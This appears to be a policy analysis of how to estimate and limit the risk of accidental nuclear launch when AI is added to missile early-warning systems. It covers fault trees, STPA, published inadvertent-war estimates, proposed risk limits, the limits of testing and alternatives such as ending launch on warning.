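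In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021), Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues studied AI aids for air and missile defence in a similar way. They drew trees of failure modes for three scenarios and rated the risks on a matrix. Possible failures include faulty training data, crews who distrust the software, and an AI that chooses the wrong action when another AI disagrees with it.

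A *fault tree* traces an accident back to its possible causes. For a launch on a false warning, the warning must reach leaders AND they must order a launch. For it to reach them, a sensor error OR a computer fault must cause a false alarm, AND officers must fail to stop it. The analyst adds the rates joined by OR and multiplies by the probabilities joined by AND. Suppose sensors and computers each cause one serious false alarm every two years, officers fail to stop one in ten, and leaders order a launch on 1% of the warnings that reach them. Then 0.1 false warnings a year reach leaders, and the risk of a launch is 0.001 a year. The risk is higher if the failures share a cause.

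Accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers intended. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these cases, which Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes as unsafe interactions among components that may not have failed. INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing too early and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Analysts map who controls what and what information each controller receives, then ask what would happen if each command or report were missing, wrong, early or late.

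Nuclear warning offers a possible example. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as saying that NORAD staff in a nuclear crisis would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Suppose a classifier receives unfamiliar data in a crisis and abstains, as its designers intended, but the program that receives its output records an outage. Staff who followed this practice would count the abstention as evidence of an attack. A list of component failures would not include this case, because no component has failed.

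The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced 59 of its staff to STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But the sessions were exploratory, and the staff noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' skill. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) applied a system-theoretic analysis to American missile defence, which combines elements that began as independent projects. A fusion model for warning data would similarly combine separate systems.

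STPA produces no probabilities, but it can find branches that are missing from a fault tree. According to *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), analysts who rely on the US defence department's risk matrix overlook hazards they cannot quantify. A complete fault tree for American nuclear command, which has 200 or more systems, is probably not feasible anyway.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

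Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because its leaders mistook a false alarm for an attack. They call this inadvertent war. They used public sources and assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one.

In calm periods, a false alarm leads to a launch only after all three kinds of warning conference (missile display, threat assessment and missile attack). It gets past the first conference only if a second kind of sensor confirms it. The tree also includes nuclear terrorism that leaders mistake for a rival's attack, but this adds little to the risk.

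By Blair's account, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. If that is still the practice, dual phenomenology gives the least protection in a crisis, when it is most needed, because the expectation of an attack can take the place of the second sensor.

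Barrett and colleagues therefore count single-sensor alarms that officers cannot explain before time runs out. If leaders have w minutes to decide and officers need y minutes on average to explain an alarm, then:

P(alarm still unexplained) = e^(−w ÷ y)

If explaining an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average, about 1% of alarms remain unexplained after 16 minutes. If a submarine is so close to the coast that there is no time to explain an alarm, every alarm remains unexplained.

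| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a US-Russian crisis begins in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
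| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a calm period | 0 to 100%, averaging about 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that they launch in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

The probabilities in the last two rows reflect a lack of data more than evidence. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated that assumption with the known cases. Under this method, something that has never happened in n opportunities has an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). The estimate is therefore one in three when there has been one occasion, on which a leader did not launch, and one in two when there have been no occasions.

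They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch in calm periods too | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The first median equals about one war in 110 years, but the results around it differ by a factor of 350. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. Some inputs are probably too high, including the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism. But the tree leaves out many possible failures and assumes that false alarms and crises coincide only by chance. The false-alarm records were already thirty years old in 2013.

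Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the yearly chance that deterrence fails, from all causes, at about 1%. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from Hellman, so his estimate is not independent confirmation of theirs.

The model is more useful for showing which unknowns matter most, including the time available for a decision, the number of threat assessment conferences and the chance that leaders would launch. AI might give leaders more time and reduce the number of conferences. If leaders have 16 minutes, the formula above implies that two more minutes would cut the share of alarms still unexplained when time runs out from about 1% to 0.6%. But nobody has checked the formula against real alarms.

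### Borrowing limits from nuclear power

An estimate also has to be judged against a standard. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that nuclear-armed states should adopt similar limits. Governments would first agree that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use, then set a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

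Each country could decide how to meet the limit. Saltini and Pan use the commission's example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatically. To check compliance, analysts could use an event tree, which starts from one fault and follows what happens next. If an AI invents data about a threat, backup systems might correct it, or operators might catch the error by comparing it with the sensor data. The risk from that fault is the chance that every safeguard fails.

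The published estimates are far above the proposed limit. Barrett's first median is 90,000 times the limit, and even the bottom of the crisis-only range is 100 times the limit. If those estimates are even roughly right, the risk from today's forces would exceed the limit even without AI. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to estimate the risk confidently, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

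Reactors are also an imperfect model because a warning system has opponents. Unlike a pump, a classifier might fail more often because someone has studied its weaknesses. An Idaho National Laboratory report notes that sabotage differs from many other safety problems, and that the commission's safety-goal policy reflects this difference.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, using a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They also accuse companies of replacing tests for a particular military task with general measures of a model's capabilities.

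Starr distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk to society of an event that kills many people at once. The choice between them matters for nuclear war. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. If a war killed half the population, that limit would permit one war every 5,000 years on average, 2,000 times as often as Saltini and Pan's example would allow.

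Khlaaf and Myers West also describe safety integrity levels, which engineers use to state how rarely a safeguard may fail when someone needs it. The strictest level allows failure between 0.001% and 0.01% of the time. If 0.1 false warnings a year reached leaders, the remaining checks could fail no more than 0.0001% of the time to meet Saltini and Pan's limit, a tenth of the lowest rate in that level. People deciding within minutes could hardly achieve this. A government could meet the limit only by making false warnings extremely rare or by no longer launching on warning.

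The criticism applies best to language models and other general-purpose systems, whose makers cannot test every use, and less to a classifier built and tested for one job. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to approve software merely because it makes fewer errors than an officer. But a fixed limit could block software that would make a dangerous system safer. A government needs to know both whether AI improves on today's system and whether the result is acceptable.

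Even the civilian standards could be weakened. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, reports that AI companies' demand for electricity has put regulators under pressure to reconsider long-established principles of nuclear safety.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose a government is deciding whether to add AI to its warning system. The figures here are invented. Today 0.1 false warnings a year reach leaders, and the remaining checks fail to prevent a launch order 1% of the time. The risk of a launch order based on a false warning is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0010 a year.

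With AI, only 0.03 false warnings a year reach leaders, but people trust these warnings more, so the checks fail 2% of the time. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites further evidence of such deference from aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The risk still falls, to 0.0006 a year, but AI would lose its advantage if the checks failed more than 3.3% of the time.

That threshold depends heavily on how good the checks are today. If leaders already launched on one false warning in three, the average that Barrett and colleagues assumed for calm periods, today's risk would be 0.033 a year. AI would then reduce the risk even if leaders launched on every remaining false warning, because only 0.03 such warnings a year would reach them.

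AI could also cause a new type of false warning. If these reached leaders 0.01 times a year and the checks missed 5% of them, because nobody had seen such errors before, they would add 0.0005 to the annual risk of war. The total would be 0.0011, 10% higher than today. A government that counted only false warnings would see them fall by 60%, from 0.1 to 0.04 a year, and would miss the increase in risk.

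The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by an engineer with nearly forty years' experience of safety in complex systems, makes a similar point without numbers. It attributes the absence of losses from past false alarms to very conservative engineering, and warns against untrustworthy new techniques. In the worked example, AI is no longer worthwhile if new-type warnings reach leaders more often than about once in 125 years (0.008 times a year).

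The calculation should also include missed attacks. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and AI cuts the share of attacks that the system misses or reports too late from 5% to 1%. In the table, W, the harm of starting a war by mistake, is 9, and D, the extra harm of not responding to a real attack in time, is 1.

| Over 100,000 years | Launches on a false warning | Attacks missed | Total harm |
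|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 5 | 905 |
| AI, without new types of error | 60 | 1 | 541 |
| AI, with new types of error | 110 | 1 | 991 |

Missed attacks barely affect the result, because real attacks are rare and the damage from the incoming warheads happens whether or not the system gives warning. The last row would be better than today only if a missed attack did at least two and a half times as much extra harm as starting a war by mistake.

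Deterrence could matter much more. If better detection made a rival 10% less likely to attack, it would prevent ten wars over the same period, enough to offset the ten extra launches on false warnings. If the software frightened a rival into being 10% more likely to attack, it would roughly double the loss. No evidence shows how large either effect would be, so an estimate should give a range that includes both.

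### What a record without failures can prove

If failures happen randomly at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So if a test lasting T years produces no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ T a year.

To show that fewer than 0.03 false warnings a year reach leaders, the government would need about 100 years in which none did. A single one would lengthen the test to nearly 160 years. Demonstrating Saltini and Pan's limit this way would take 30 million years. Barrett and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without an inadvertent nuclear war. That record rules out only a yearly risk above about 8%.

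Testing software on large numbers of routine events doesn't solve the problem. Space Force personnel follow about 78,000 potential missile events a year. If software handled a year's events without a serious error, testers could say that its error rate was below 1 in 26,000, but that would still allow up to three serious errors a year.

Testing the people takes fewer trials. To show that checks fail less than 3.3% of the time, crews would need to handle about 90 realistic false warnings without a failure. But if the true failure rate were 2%, which is low enough to justify the software in the example, the crews would have only a 16% chance of passing, so the test would usually reject a system that deserved approval. The checks also include the president, who is unlikely to take part in 90 rehearsals.

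### Simulation, parallel running and safety cases

Testers can simulate thousands of attacks, far more than history provides. If software detects all of 3,000 simulated attacks, testers can be confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind. But they cannot learn from more simulations whether a real attack would resemble the simulated ones. For example, if there is a 5% chance that intelligence about a new missile is wrong in a way that would make the software miss it, the chance of missing a real attack by that missile is at least 5%, however many simulated attacks the software detects.

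Field testing therefore normally goes further. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a sequence from war games and simulation to trials with live forces, then continued testing in service. For warning software, a sensible intermediate stage would be to run it in parallel on live sensor data, without showing its output to officers on duty or letting it trigger an alert. Engineers would later compare its judgements with what happened.

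Parallel running is the best available test for false alarms, because the clouds, fires, rocket launches and sensor faults are real. It reveals much less about missed attacks, since a nuclear attack is unlikely during the trial. It also cannot measure how much officers would trust the software, because they never see its output. A second crew in a separate room could work with the output, but its members would know that their decisions had no real consequences.

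The length of a parallel trial limits what it can prove. Two years without a serious false alarm show only that the rate is below about 1.5 a year, and each update to the model weakens that evidence. A trial can still easily reveal frequent faults, and any serious false alarm it produces would be a strong reason to stop.

A *safety case* organises such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a filter on infrared tracks, developers might argue that it cannot hide an attack because officers can always see the tracks it marks as false. They would support this with the software's design, tests of the display and records of whether officers open those tracks. They would also list "defeaters", the engineering term for anything that would undermine the argument, such as a workload so heavy that nobody looked. Independent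 reviewers should search for defeaters too, because developers tend to look for evidence in their own favour.

Khlaaf and Myers West stress that a safety case only shows whether a system meets a limit that someone else has set. They criticise Google DeepMind for blurring the distinction between setting a limit and showing that a system meets it in its Frontier Safety Framework.

For rare failures, a safety case based on design can be stronger than one based on testing. Nobody can run a 100-year trial, but engineers can verify that radar data reach officers by a route that bypasses the model. That route would limit the damage from the model's errors, though verifying it would not show how often they occur.

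### Other ways to get the same benefit

The government should compare AI with other ways of reducing the risk, as well as with today's system. The next table uses the same invented figures and three further assumptions: a new sensor would stop half of all false warnings before they reached leaders, a fifth of false warnings come from peaceful launches, and advance notice of those launches would prevent nine in ten of the false warnings they cause.

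| Over 100,000 years | Launches on a false warning | Attacks missed or not answered in time | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 5 | 905 |
| Launch notification | 82 | 5 | 743 |
| Additional sensor | 50 | 5 | 455 |
| Lower alert half the time | 50 | about 53 | about 503 |
| No launch on warning | 0 | 100 | 100 |

*More sensors* help most if they rely on different physics from the existing ones. They are expensive and can introduce new errors, as the Soviet satellites did in 1983. But they give officers more evidence instead of a new interpretation of the same evidence, so they are less likely to weaken the existing checks.

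*Launch notification* is cheap and does not require anyone to trust new software. It helps with only one kind of false warning, and only if the message reaches the radar crews, which did not happen in 1995. It also requires some cooperation between rivals. The Arms Control Association's *Risky Business* argues that tools for avoiding misunderstandings become more necessary when treaties no longer limit nuclear arsenals.

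*Ending launch on warning* has by far the largest effect in the table, because it protects against every kind of false warning, including kinds nobody has thought of. Its drawback is that the silo-based missiles might not survive a real attack. The example may overstate this drawback, because it assumes that a president who received a timely warning would always manage to launch them.

The main objection is that a rival might be more tempted to attack if it knew the missiles would stay in their silos. With these figures, and if a deliberate war did as much harm as a mistaken one, an attack would have to become about 80% more likely to cancel the benefit over today's system, and about 44% more likely to make AI without new types of error the better choice. How much more tempted a rival would be depends mainly on how many submarines would survive to retaliate.

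Some groups have long supported such a change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch brings no appreciable security benefit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the United States and Russia to end this "prompt-launch" status, and wants nuclear-armed states to review their warning systems continuously for cyber weaknesses. Critics reply that neither side could easily verify the other's alert level, and that one might secretly return its forces to alert first.

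Barrett and colleagues tested a compromise in which a country secretly lowers its alert level half the time so that a rival never knows when to strike. In their model, the median risk fell from 0.009 to 0.007 a year if one country did this and to 0.005 if both did. The result follows almost directly from their assumption that a country on lowered alert would never launch on a false alarm.

Their other option was to keep missile submarines far from the rival's coast, which would give its leaders more time to work out what caused an alarm. The median risk fell by two-thirds, to 0.003, if both countries did so credibly, and to 0.005 if only one did. This promise would also be hard to verify because submarines survive by hiding, and a country that broke it could achieve greater surprise. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Barrett and colleagues worked, cautions against recommending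 either measure before analysts check how it would affect the risk of deliberate war.

A government could combine any of these measures with AI, and some would make AI safer to use. If leaders did not plan to launch before the first warheads landed, officers could wait for radar data whenever the software flagged an attack. A new type of error would then be much less likely to start a war.
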